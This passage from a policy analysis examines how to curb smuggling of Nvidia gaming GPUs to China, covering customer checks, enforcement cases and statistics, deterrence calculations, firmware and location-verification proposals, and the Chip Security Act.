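It seems reasonable to require a signed end-use statement, an ownership check and inclusion in the quarterly report once a buyer reaches 50 cards in 12 months. Even 49 cards cost about $343,000, so a buyer near the threshold is almost certainly a business and should be able to answer a few questions. Notice to BIS before shipment could still begin at 478 cards, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold.

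Even 245 front companies, at $5,000 each, would add only about 1.5% to the price of 12,000 cards. But each would also have to open a distributor account, give an address and pass for a real business. To make that difficult, distributors must add up orders from companies that share an owner, address or bank account, and BIS must compare reports from different distributors.

### How many alarms would be false

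Diversion is rare among ordinary sales, so even a good check will mostly flag honest buyers. In an illustrative market of 1,000,000 single-card sales, 1%, or 10,000, are diverted. A check that catches 90% of diverted cards and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 9,000 diverted cards and 49,500 legitimate ones.

The check flags 9,000 diverted cards and misses 1,000. It also flags 49,500 (5%) of the 990,000 lawful sales. Sellers would have to investigate 58,500 flagged sales, and only 15% of them involve diverted cards. If each took half an hour, the work would occupy about 15 people for a year.

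Now suppose some buyers place larger orders, and sellers check only orders of 50 cards or more, with the same accuracy as before. Assume these orders contain 2% of lawful cards and 80% of diverted cards. The lawful share is low because this example covers sales to users, not distributors' sales to shops.

| What sellers check | Cards checked | Cards flagged | Of those, diverted | Diverted cards missed |
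|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sale | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 9,000 (15%) | 1,000 |
| Orders of 50 cards or more | 27,800 | 8,190 | 7,200 (88%) | 2,800 |
| The same, after half of the diverted cards in large orders move to small ones | 23,800 | 4,590 | 3,600 (78%) | 6,400 |

The threshold cuts false alarms from 49,500 cards to 990 because 29% of the cards in large orders are diverted, compared with 1% of all cards. At an average of 100 cards an order, sellers would have 278 orders to check and about 82 to investigate. However, they would miss more diverted cards. If smugglers adapt, as in the last row, most flags would still be correct, but nearly two thirds of the diverted cards would get through.

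The result also depends on how often the warning signs match lawful orders. If they matched half of all lawful large orders, which is plausible for some of the flags in the May 2025 guidance, the check would wrongly flag 9,900 cards instead of 990, and only 42% of all flagged cards would be diverted cards.

A distributor screens accounts rather than individual cards. If 1% of 2,000 shops and system builders are diverting cards, the same check flags 117 accounts, of which only 18, again 15%, are diverters. A few compliance officers could investigate 117 accounts properly, though, and closing one bad account might stop the diversion of hundreds of cards. The distributor should question flagged customers before refusing them, because refusing all 117 would cut off 99 honest businesses.

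### Megaspeed and Nvidia's own checks

The best-documented test of these duties concerns data-center GPUs. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of the Chinese gaming business 7Road, quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips after June 2024, according to a lawmakers' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, citing Bloomberg, reported that US officials noticed Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed able to hold. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

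A supplier could have made the same comparison. At roughly $30,000 a GPU, $4.8 billion would buy up to 160,000 chips, which would draw 112 megawatts before cooling. The real number of chips was probably lower, because servers and networking would take some of the money. Even so, a customer on that scale should be able to show where its power comes from.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their own chronology in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal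 investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

The sequence suggests Nvidia's checks did not stop the sales until investigators asked about them, although it doesn't show what Nvidia knew before then. Commerce had to request the sales records several months or more after opening its investigation. A standing requirement to report large orders would have given officials those records earlier.

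At the start of October 2026, Dent wrote that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling (*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). The New York Times then reported that officials believed Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang publicly acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive who, according to press reports, was an intelligence operative. Nvidia opened an internal investigation, and Huang resigned on November 12, effective immediately. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) named the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. President Trump had said a few days earlier that he hadn't heard that Huang had "done anything wrong" (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped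 in*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how the government handled the Megaspeed case. Stanciuc relayed a New York Times report that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The two departments said they issued their statement partly to correct inaccurate reporting, and said the case had moved to a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department. Both accounts could be partly true, since Commerce would have stopped leading the case either way. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader allegation, that smuggling cases involving Nvidia chips had "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. If that is right, more reports from sellers would achieve little unless agencies outside Commerce could also see them.

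Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave Nvidia's board and its outside lawyers until November 25 to explain how the company oversaw export compliance. On November 22 he said Nvidia had not yet answered, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia has until November 25 to explain suspicions about chips* (2026). He wanted to know how far up the company any failures had gone and said it might have a culture of noncompliance, though he did not present this as a finding. The board was still conducting an independent investigation.

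Nvidia would find it harder to screen buyers of gaming cards. Twelve thousand RTX 5090s cost about $84 million, less than 2% of what Megaspeed spent, and a buyer could split the order among several distributors that Nvidia does not deal with directly.

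## Finding and punishing diversion

Customer checks and sales reports give BIS leads, but they deter smuggling only if investigators catch enough smugglers and the penalties are severe. American prosecutors have brought at least two cases in which gaming cards were reportedly among the goods. According to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, investigators in both cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

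### How violations come to light

Exporters must file electronically for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for anything that needs an export license regardless of value, as BIS special agent Tyler Fox explains in an affidavit (Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*). Investigators can compare these filings with a company's invoices and bank records. But the filings rely on exporters to describe their goods accurately, and in the case Fox investigated, the exporters allegedly declared data-center GPUs as ordinary electrical parts.

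Customs officers can open shipments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can detain goods while it checks them or seize them. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS detained goods 705 times and seized them 232 times, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, but those totals cover every kind of controlled good. American officers cannot open a box that travels from a factory in Vietnam to a distributor in Singapore, so for most gaming cards they depend on foreign customs services.

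BIS also visits buyers. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 54 of them before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Visits work well for server halls, where an officer can count machines. They are useless for cards in gamers' homes, but an officer could visit a distributor's warehouse and compare its stock and sales records with the cards it received. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummy servers to do so, as Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

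Tips can produce results much faster. On May 10, 2025, agents heard about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse that were supposedly bound for China. They visited two days later, one of them undercover, and BIS then detained the goods. An employee of one of the companies involved later agreed to give investigators information. By Fox's account, the conspiracy had been running for 18 months before the tip, since November 2023.

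Bank records are useful because the money often comes from the real buyer. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and investigators can obtain account records once they have a suspect. In both gaming-card cases, prosecutors cite payments that did not match the declared sale.

Sellers sometimes stop a purchase themselves. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no GPUs from the company. They may still have obtained chips from another supplier, and a gaming-card buyer has far more shops to try.

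### BIS's staff and results

BIS enforces all US controls on dual-use goods, from aircraft parts to toxins, with a small staff. In 2024 it had roughly 150 special agents in the United States and about a dozen export control officers at embassies and consulates. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026, and BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel during 2026.

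The overseas officers carried out about 1,620 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, about 88% of the total. If there were still a dozen officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two every working week. They could add few visits to graphics-card distributors unless BIS hired more officers or dropped other checks.

Enforcement increased in 2025. BIS counted 162 indictments, up from 112 in 2024, and about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, up from $16 million. But a few large corporate cases account for much of the money. The software company Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. The other 52 civil cases averaged about $250,000, a figure more relevant to a small exporter of graphics cards.

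BIS investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, with prison sentences totaling 2,668 months. The average was 41 months per conviction, counting companies and defendants who received no prison time. It is at best a rough guide to sentences for chip smuggling, because some of the convictions were for gun-running, money laundering and, in a case with a 16-year sentence, cocaine.

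### ALX Solutions

In August 2025 federal agents in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, who ran a company called ALX Solutions in El Monte. Prosecutors charged them with violating the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* summarizes the allegations:

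- **Goods.** From October 2022 to July 2025 the two allegedly exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a license.
- **Shipments.** Investigators identified a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones. They went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia.
- **Payments.** ALX received no money from the companies that were supposedly buying the goods. It did receive payments from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.
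- **Paperwork.** The December 2024 shipment carried a false label and contained GPUs that needed a license for China.
- **Messages.** Agents searched the office and found messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade the law.

The department's release describes a chip designed specifically for AI, which fits a data-center GPU, but does not name any card. News reports on the complaint also listed RTX 4090s, so the trade seems to have included gaming cards as well. Their share of the value is unknown.

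The RTX 4090 came under export control in November 2023, more than a year into the alleged export period. To count RTX 4090s against the defendants, prosecutors would have to show when each batch left.

A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang. The court took no pleas at that first appearance and set the arraignment for September 11, 2025. Both defendants are presumed innocent.

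### Earthmade Computer

In the second, much larger case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. A grand jury had indicted him two days earlier on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) lists three counts: conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling count carries up to 10 (IANS, *US man charged in $300 million China tech case*, 2026).

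Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought controlled servers, gave American manufacturers false documents about the users, and sent the machines through Malaysia and Singapore. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and do not pay for them, so the payments were a strong warning sign.

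The indictment details one transaction in which Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024 and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list disclosed that the servers contained GPUs that needed a license for China, so the alleged deception was about the destination, not the goods. In March 2024, two and a half years before the arrest, another member of the group allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

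Rajaraman and colleagues list the servers' GPUs as the A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026) also lists the two gaming cards. Neither source gives quantities. The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, far more than a server with eight RTX 4090s would have cost, so that order was almost certainly for data-center GPUs. The RTX 5090 is hard to reconcile with the alleged dates because it went on sale only in January 2025. Either some of the conduct came later than the dates prosecutors publicized, or the card appears in the indictment for another reason.

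Lui has been charged but not convicted. The Justice Department did not say who made the servers (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

### The large server cases

The table puts the two gaming-card cases beside the main cases about data-center GPUs. The values are prosecutors' figures.

| Case | Goods | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged in August 2025 |
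| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $60 million of GPUs bought by one Houston company | Guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner; other defendants charged |
| Super Micro | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; three other defendants charged |
| Alabama and Florida group | GPUs and computers, in deals worth about $3.9 million | Four men charged in November 2025 |

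An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper led to the New Jersey warehouse. Fox's complaint accuses Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent, of joining the conspiracy in May 2025. After BIS detained the GPUs, Yuan and others allegedly prepared a false story about the customer to get them back. One alleged conspirator, who thought the undercover agent had stolen the GPUs, offered $1 million for their release.

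In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027, according to Patel. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive when the Department of Justice announced the charges (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). On December 8, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, to the case and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed (Faisal, *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, 2026).

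### Why gaming cards are harder to police

A case about gaming cards usually recovers less for the same work. At October 2026 prices, one of Earthmade's $281,000 servers cost as much as 40 RTX 5090s, and the Super Micro servers together cost as much as 357,000 of the cards. Agents have to interview witnesses, obtain bank records and translate messages whether a ring moves 400 cards or 400 servers. With so few agents, BIS has good reason to pursue server cases first.

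Diversion is also harder to detect when a product has many sellers. A buyer who wants 27 AI servers has to approach one of a few manufacturers or their partners, and the order leaves a record of quotations and delivery dates. The same money would buy more than 1,000 RTX 5090s, which a smuggling ring could collect from dozens of shops in several countries without any one order standing out.

Customs officers also have trouble recognizing an illegal shipment. An H200 on its way to China without a license is plainly a violation, but an RTX 5090 may be going lawfully to a Chinese university under NAC or to a shop in Dubai under ACA, and its box looks much like that of an uncontrolled RTX 5080. The officer has to identify the model and then check the buyer. BIS could make identification easier by giving customs services in the main trading hubs a short list of controlled gaming cards, with photographs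 and part numbers, but officers would still need records from sellers to check the buyer.

### What detection rate would deter a smuggler

A smuggler who cares only about money will make a shipment if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Call the gain from a successful shipment *G*, the loss if caught *L*, and the chance of being caught *p*. The shipment breaks even when (1 − *p*) × *G* = *p* × *L*, which gives:

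*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If investigators catch a larger share of shipments than this, smuggling loses money on average.

Suppose a smuggler buys RTX 5090s in the United States for $7,000 each and sells them in China for $13,000, roughly the price Peddie mentioned for illegal sales. The smuggler gains $6,000 on each card sold, before paying for freight and middlemen, and loses $7,000 on each card seized. The smuggler would therefore break even if 46% of the cards were seized (6,000 / 13,000).

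Penalties lower that rate. BIS can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The table values the goods at their purchase price. For prison, it uses the average sentence of 41 months and assumes that the smuggler would pay $200,000 to avoid each year, or $684,000 in all.

| Cards in the shipment | Loss of the cards only | Cards and maximum civil fine | Cards and prison | All three |
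|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 46% | 22% | 30% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 22% | 44% | 22% |

Prison deters small shipments most. A sentence of 41 months far outweighs the $60,000 that ten cards would earn, but it is a much weaker deterrent when a shipment would earn $6 million. Judges can narrow this difference by giving longer sentences for larger crimes.

The cases allow only a crude estimate of the detection rate. Investigators identified at least 21 shipments by ALX and described the contents of one as falsely labeled. If that was the only one they caught, the rate was about 5%. In the Alabama and Florida case, the authorities stopped two of the four alleged shipments (Fortune, 2025), a rate of 50%. Both figures come from groups that agents eventually found. Undiscovered groups have a detection rate of zero, so the true average is lower.

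At a 5% chance of detection, only the ten-card shipment is unprofitable, and only if the smuggler gets both the maximum fine and a prison sentence. A shipment of 100 cards would still earn about $430,000 on average after all three losses. The calculation also overstates the risk to smugglers because it assumes that every detection ends in a penalty, while BIS detains or seizes goods far more often than it wins convictions.

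A smuggler who keeps shipping will probably be caught eventually. With a 5% risk each time, the chance of getting 21 shipments through is only 34%. But if the 21st were caught, the first 20, at 100 cards each, would have earned $12 million, several times the combined cost of the lost cards, the fine and the sentence. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether courts can confiscate the earlier profits. Courts ordered $81.5 million in forfeitures in BIS cases in fiscal 2025. Confiscation works best when the defendant owns a business or a house in the United States, and much less well when the profits are in Hong Kong.

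An organizer who stays in China risks only the goods, so the first column of the table applies. Investigators would have to stop nearly half of all shipments to make the trade unprofitable. If an RTX 5090 sold in China for only 10% more than in the United States, stopping one shipment in eleven would be enough. Anything that narrows the price difference, such as a wider choice of lawful cards in China, makes enforcement easier. Tighter controls make cards scarcer there, which widens the difference and makes the trade more profitable.

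### More staff

The table suggests that BIS should raise the detection rate before it asks for harsher penalties. At a detection rate of 5%, deterring a 100-card shipment would take a total loss of $11.4 million, about four times the total in the table. At 10%, it would take $5.4 million. At 18%, existing penalties would be enough if BIS and the courts imposed them in full.

More than tripling the detection rate would be hard for an agency with so many other duties. New staff would achieve more by checking distributors in trading hubs, where one visit can cover thousands of cards and records show who bought them, than by searching luggage for single cards. An extra officer in Singapore or Dubai could also learn what local officials already know, as the alleged email in the Earthmade case suggests.

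Faster investigations would help too. Prosecutors charged the ALX defendants 34 months after the first alleged export, and agents arrested Lui 33 months after the order for 27 servers. Both delays are longer than a generation of gaming cards, so the buyer could have used the hardware for most of its best years. Detaining hardware at the warehouse, as happened in New Jersey, keeps the computing power out of China even if nobody is convicted.

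### Rewards for whistleblowers

Warehouse workers, freight agents and salespeople often know about a diversion long before investigators do. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025 to let BIS pay such people for information. The usual model for such payments is the program run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases worth more than $1 million.

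On those terms, an informant who exposed a 100-card shipment could receive between $140,000 and $420,000 if BIS collected the maximum civil fine. That is several years' pay for a warehouse worker. But the informant would receive nothing for exposing a ten-card shipment, or for a case that ended in the typical civil penalty of about $250,000. Rewards would therefore mostly expose large rings and distributors, which is a reasonable priority because those cases supply enough cards for a cluster.

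Rewards have to compete with what smugglers will pay for silence, and the $1 million offer in New Jersey suggests how much they can offer. Payment also depends on the government collecting the fine. If the only defendants are an empty front company and a fugitive, the informant gets nothing, which may make potential informants hesitate. BIS could instead pay a smaller fixed sum when a tip leads to a seizure. This would cost more public money, but informants would not have to wait years for a court case.

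BIS would also need staff to read the tips. Many would probably concern honest system builders and gaming cafés, but asking informants for documents or serial numbers would remove many of the weak tips.

### Heavier penalties

Raising the maximum prison sentence would probably change little. The law already allows 20 years for each violation, almost six times the average sentence in BIS cases, and a higher maximum would not affect defendants who stay abroad.

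A higher civil fine would have more effect in theory. If BIS could impose fines of four times a shipment's value, the break-even rate for 100 cards would fall from 22% to 15% for a smuggler who faced a fine and no prison. That is still three times the rate in the ALX example. The higher limit would matter mainly to companies with assets to lose, such as manufacturers and established distributors. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, for exports to a listed entity.

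For a distributor, losing the right to handle American goods may be worse than any fine. BIS issued 29 denial orders, which bar a person or company from taking part in exports, after convictions in fiscal 2025. An honest wholesaler that depends on Nvidia cards would work hard to avoid such an order, but the owners of a front company would open another company.

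## Restricting how cards are used after sale

If most smuggled shipments get through, another option is to make a card less useful or easier to find once it reaches a prohibited user. Nvidia and its board makers could change the terms on which they support a card, or build limits into its software or circuits.

### Driver terms, warranties and support

A graphics card needs a driver, the software that lets other programs use it. Nvidia licenses its GeForce driver separately from the card. Since about the end of 2017, that license has prohibited using the driver in data centers, except for blockchain processing (the calculations behind cryptocurrencies). Nvidia could sue a user who breaks this term, but BIS cannot enforce it, because breaching a private license does not by itself violate the EAR.

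IAPS proposes two further penalties for using gaming cards in data centers in countries of concern. Makers that suspected such use would void the card's warranty and publicly refuse customer support and software updates to the organization responsible.

Losing the warranty would cost a large buyer little. If 5% of cards failed within the warranty period, a company with 12,000 RTX 5090s would have to replace 600 at its own expense. At $7,000 each, that would add $4.2 million, or 5%, to the cost of the cards. Buyers in China already pay almost twice the American price for smuggled cards, and they probably can't use the warranty. The penalty would therefore mainly affect owners of cards that reached China lawfully, such as the RTX 5090 D.

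Refusing driver updates could do more harm, since new AI software sometimes needs a recent driver. But anyone can download Nvidia's gaming drivers anonymously, and a working cluster can keep running its old one. The Tsinghua researchers modified the driver themselves and published the results.

Makers would also have to decide what counts as a data center. An animation studio may keep 40 cards in a rack, and a gamer may buy a used card without knowing it came from a data center. A limit on the number of cards at one site would be clearer than judging each customer. Board makers provide most warranties, so several companies would have to adopt the same terms.

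### The mining limiter of 2021

IAPS also wants makers to explore technical ways of separating gaming cards from data-center GPUs. Nvidia tried to restrict one use of its gaming cards in early 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find one. The RTX 3060, launched that February, had a limiter that detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and roughly halved the card's mining speed without slowing games.

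The first version of Nvidia's mining limiter worked for less than three weeks. In May 2021 Nvidia began putting a stronger version on new RTX 3060s and several other models. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

The limiter did not end the shortage. The RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, but buyers often paid about twice that in 2021, and prices fell only as mining became less profitable in 2022. The limiter did not slow down games, but gamers who mined in their spare time lost income. Used cards with the limiter were also worth less to miners.

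An AI limiter would be harder to design. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation that games did not use, whereas many games run small neural networks. The software would have to distinguish those networks from a large language model, even as AI developers keep changing their methods. A fixed cap on a card's AI speed, as on the RTX 5090 D, avoids this problem because it applies to every program. Still, a limiter that worked for a year could be worth having, since each generation of gaming cards is replaced after only a little over two years.

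### Licensing through firmware

A stricter method is to make the chip stop working unless it has permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how makers could add this to AI chips by updating their firmware, the basic software stored on the device:

1. When the chip starts up, it looks for a license with a regulator's digital signature and the chip's own identification number.
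2. It checks that the license is new and records it as used.
3. It works normally while counting down the allowance, which the license states in clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps).
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives another license.

Petrie thought this would probably be simpler than the mining limiter, because the firmware does not have to recognize what the chip is doing. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The chip must reject altered or outdated firmware and have memory that its owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 had these features. Owners could still physically tamper with chips, but Petrie expected this to be difficult to do reliably on thousands of them.

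The design works much better for large companies, which Petrie assumed could handle the reporting, than for gamers. His example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run an RTX 5090 continuously for almost five days, but in the simplest version, switching off the chip forfeits any unused cycles. If 900,000 gamers turned on their PCs once a day, the regulator would have to issue about 330 million licenses a year. The card could instead request permission online at each start-up, but then an internet failure would prevent its owner from playing even offline games.

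### How a location check works

A location check can leave the card working normally and only establish roughly where it is. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second and have to cover the distance twice. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometers is:

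*d* = 100 × *t*

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 15 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Singapore on a slow connection. Timing replies to several landmark servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

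The accuracy depends on how much the timing of honest replies varies. The checker has to accept nearly all of them, including slow ones, and each millisecond of tolerance allows a chip to be about 100 kilometers of cable away from the approved site. Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing this variation with a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU and a private 5G cell at each approved site. In their simulations, the timing of honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometers. The system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometers away. On ordinary 5G, it rejected every reply only when the distance was 2,000 kilometers. They simulated one chip on an otherwise idle cell, so results might be worse in a busy data center.

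Simpler checks over the internet could be ready sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say they believe exporters or officials could introduce these checks within about a year, using security features that AI chips already have. They rate the method as highly effective, though possible to evade. Its main blind spot is the period before installation, when a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking location first, then inspecting the site by video or in person if the results look wrong.

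### Home cards and large installations

Rajaraman and colleagues designed their system for data centers and business sites, "not consumer GPUs in homes". A server normally runs all day at one address, so a missing reply is a useful warning. A gaming PC may be off for days, and its owner may sell it or take it abroad.

Suppose officials check 900,000 gaming cards once a month. Smugglers have diverted 12,000 of them and keep those offline, and 10% of the rest don't reply because their owners have switched them off or put them away. Officials would have 100,800 unresponsive cards to investigate, of which only about 12% were diverted. They would often have no current owner to contact, since even a good serial-number record usually ends with the first buyer.

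A reply from a home card can also be hard to interpret. A student who moves from Berlin to Shanghai with a gaming PC looks the same as a smuggler carrying one card. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so even location estimates as accurate as those in the 5G simulations could not always show which side a card was on.

The most serious problem is that a training cluster doesn't need an internet connection, so a smuggler can leave the cards offline if replying is voluntary. Making replies compulsory would require the card to stop working when it can't reply, which would also affect gamers with poor connections.

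Location checks make more sense for a university lab or a company that keeps many gaming cards at one address. BIS could ask for them when a buyer wants a large number of RTX 5090s under license exception NAC. For data centers, Nvidia will similarly require "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Rajaraman and colleagues point out that operators can disable Nvidia's opt-in monitoring software. A contract that requires the software at least makes disabling it a breach.

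Large buyers could also prove, without any new technology, that they still have their cards. Avellar and Grunewald recommend, among other methods, asking a customer at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips. If a lab had secretly sold 19 of its 96 RTX 5090s, a request for ten cards by randomly chosen serial numbers would include at least one missing card about 90% of the time. The lab would need replacements or its own cards back quickly, but the check would work even for computers that are never online.

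### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for data-center GPUs. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By December 9 it was in the same defense bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support had grown after Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had rehired as chief executive, testified to the Senate about chip smuggling.

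Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. This could be a timing check, a periodic inspection, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (software that disables a chip outside an approved area) or new hardware.

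The June text would not require such a mechanism for the RTX 5090. It covers products classified under 3A090 and 4A090, which would include the card, but excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also requires Commerce to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-center products. A server containing RTX 5090s and marketed for data centers might still be covered, because the test applies to whole computers as well as chips. The text preserves BIS's other enforcement powers, so BIS could probably make location checks a condition of an individual license for gaming cards.

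Opponents question whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its new requirement for neoclouds suggests it considers location checks practical, at least in data centers.

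Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the March version, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. She also thinks the deadlines are too long.

### Privacy, security and trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The June text is meant to limit this risk. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it makes security and confidentiality priorities for any later additions. The risk would still depend on how well Nvidia wrote and maintained the code, and it would be harder to manage on gaming cards because many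 owners rarely install updates.

Supporters argue that timing checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that reliable checks would let BIS approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. The privacy argument is reasonable for servers, since a rough distance reveals little about a data center whose address the seller already knows, but it is weaker for gaming cards. The June text would let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip, and a similar record for gaming cards would list private individuals and where they live.

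Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip with a location check contains other, hidden controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

Outsiders cannot easily verify such a denial. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that designers publish their work and justify each choice to international reviewers. If that did not create enough trust, rival countries could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock unless the processors agreed.

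Those remedies are meant for an international agreement in which both sides want the checks to work. China has little reason to help design a way to enforce American export controls against its own companies. A location check on gaming cards would therefore probably remain suspect in China even if independent experts found nothing wrong with it.

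## What tighter control costs legitimate users, sellers and allies

Licenses, customer checks and location checks take time and money, and most of the people who would bear that burden have nothing to do with smuggling. How much a user loses depends mainly on whether another card can do the same job.

### Gamers, artists and students

Most gamers who can't buy an RTX 5090 can play the same games on an RTX 5080, with less detail or fewer frames a second. If RTX 5090s make up 2% of desktop cards, a control on that model would leave 98% of buyers free to get the card they wanted, although some might pay more if people who wanted a 5090 bid up the price of the 5080. The control would affect far more people if BIS lowered the threshold enough to cover the RTX 5080.

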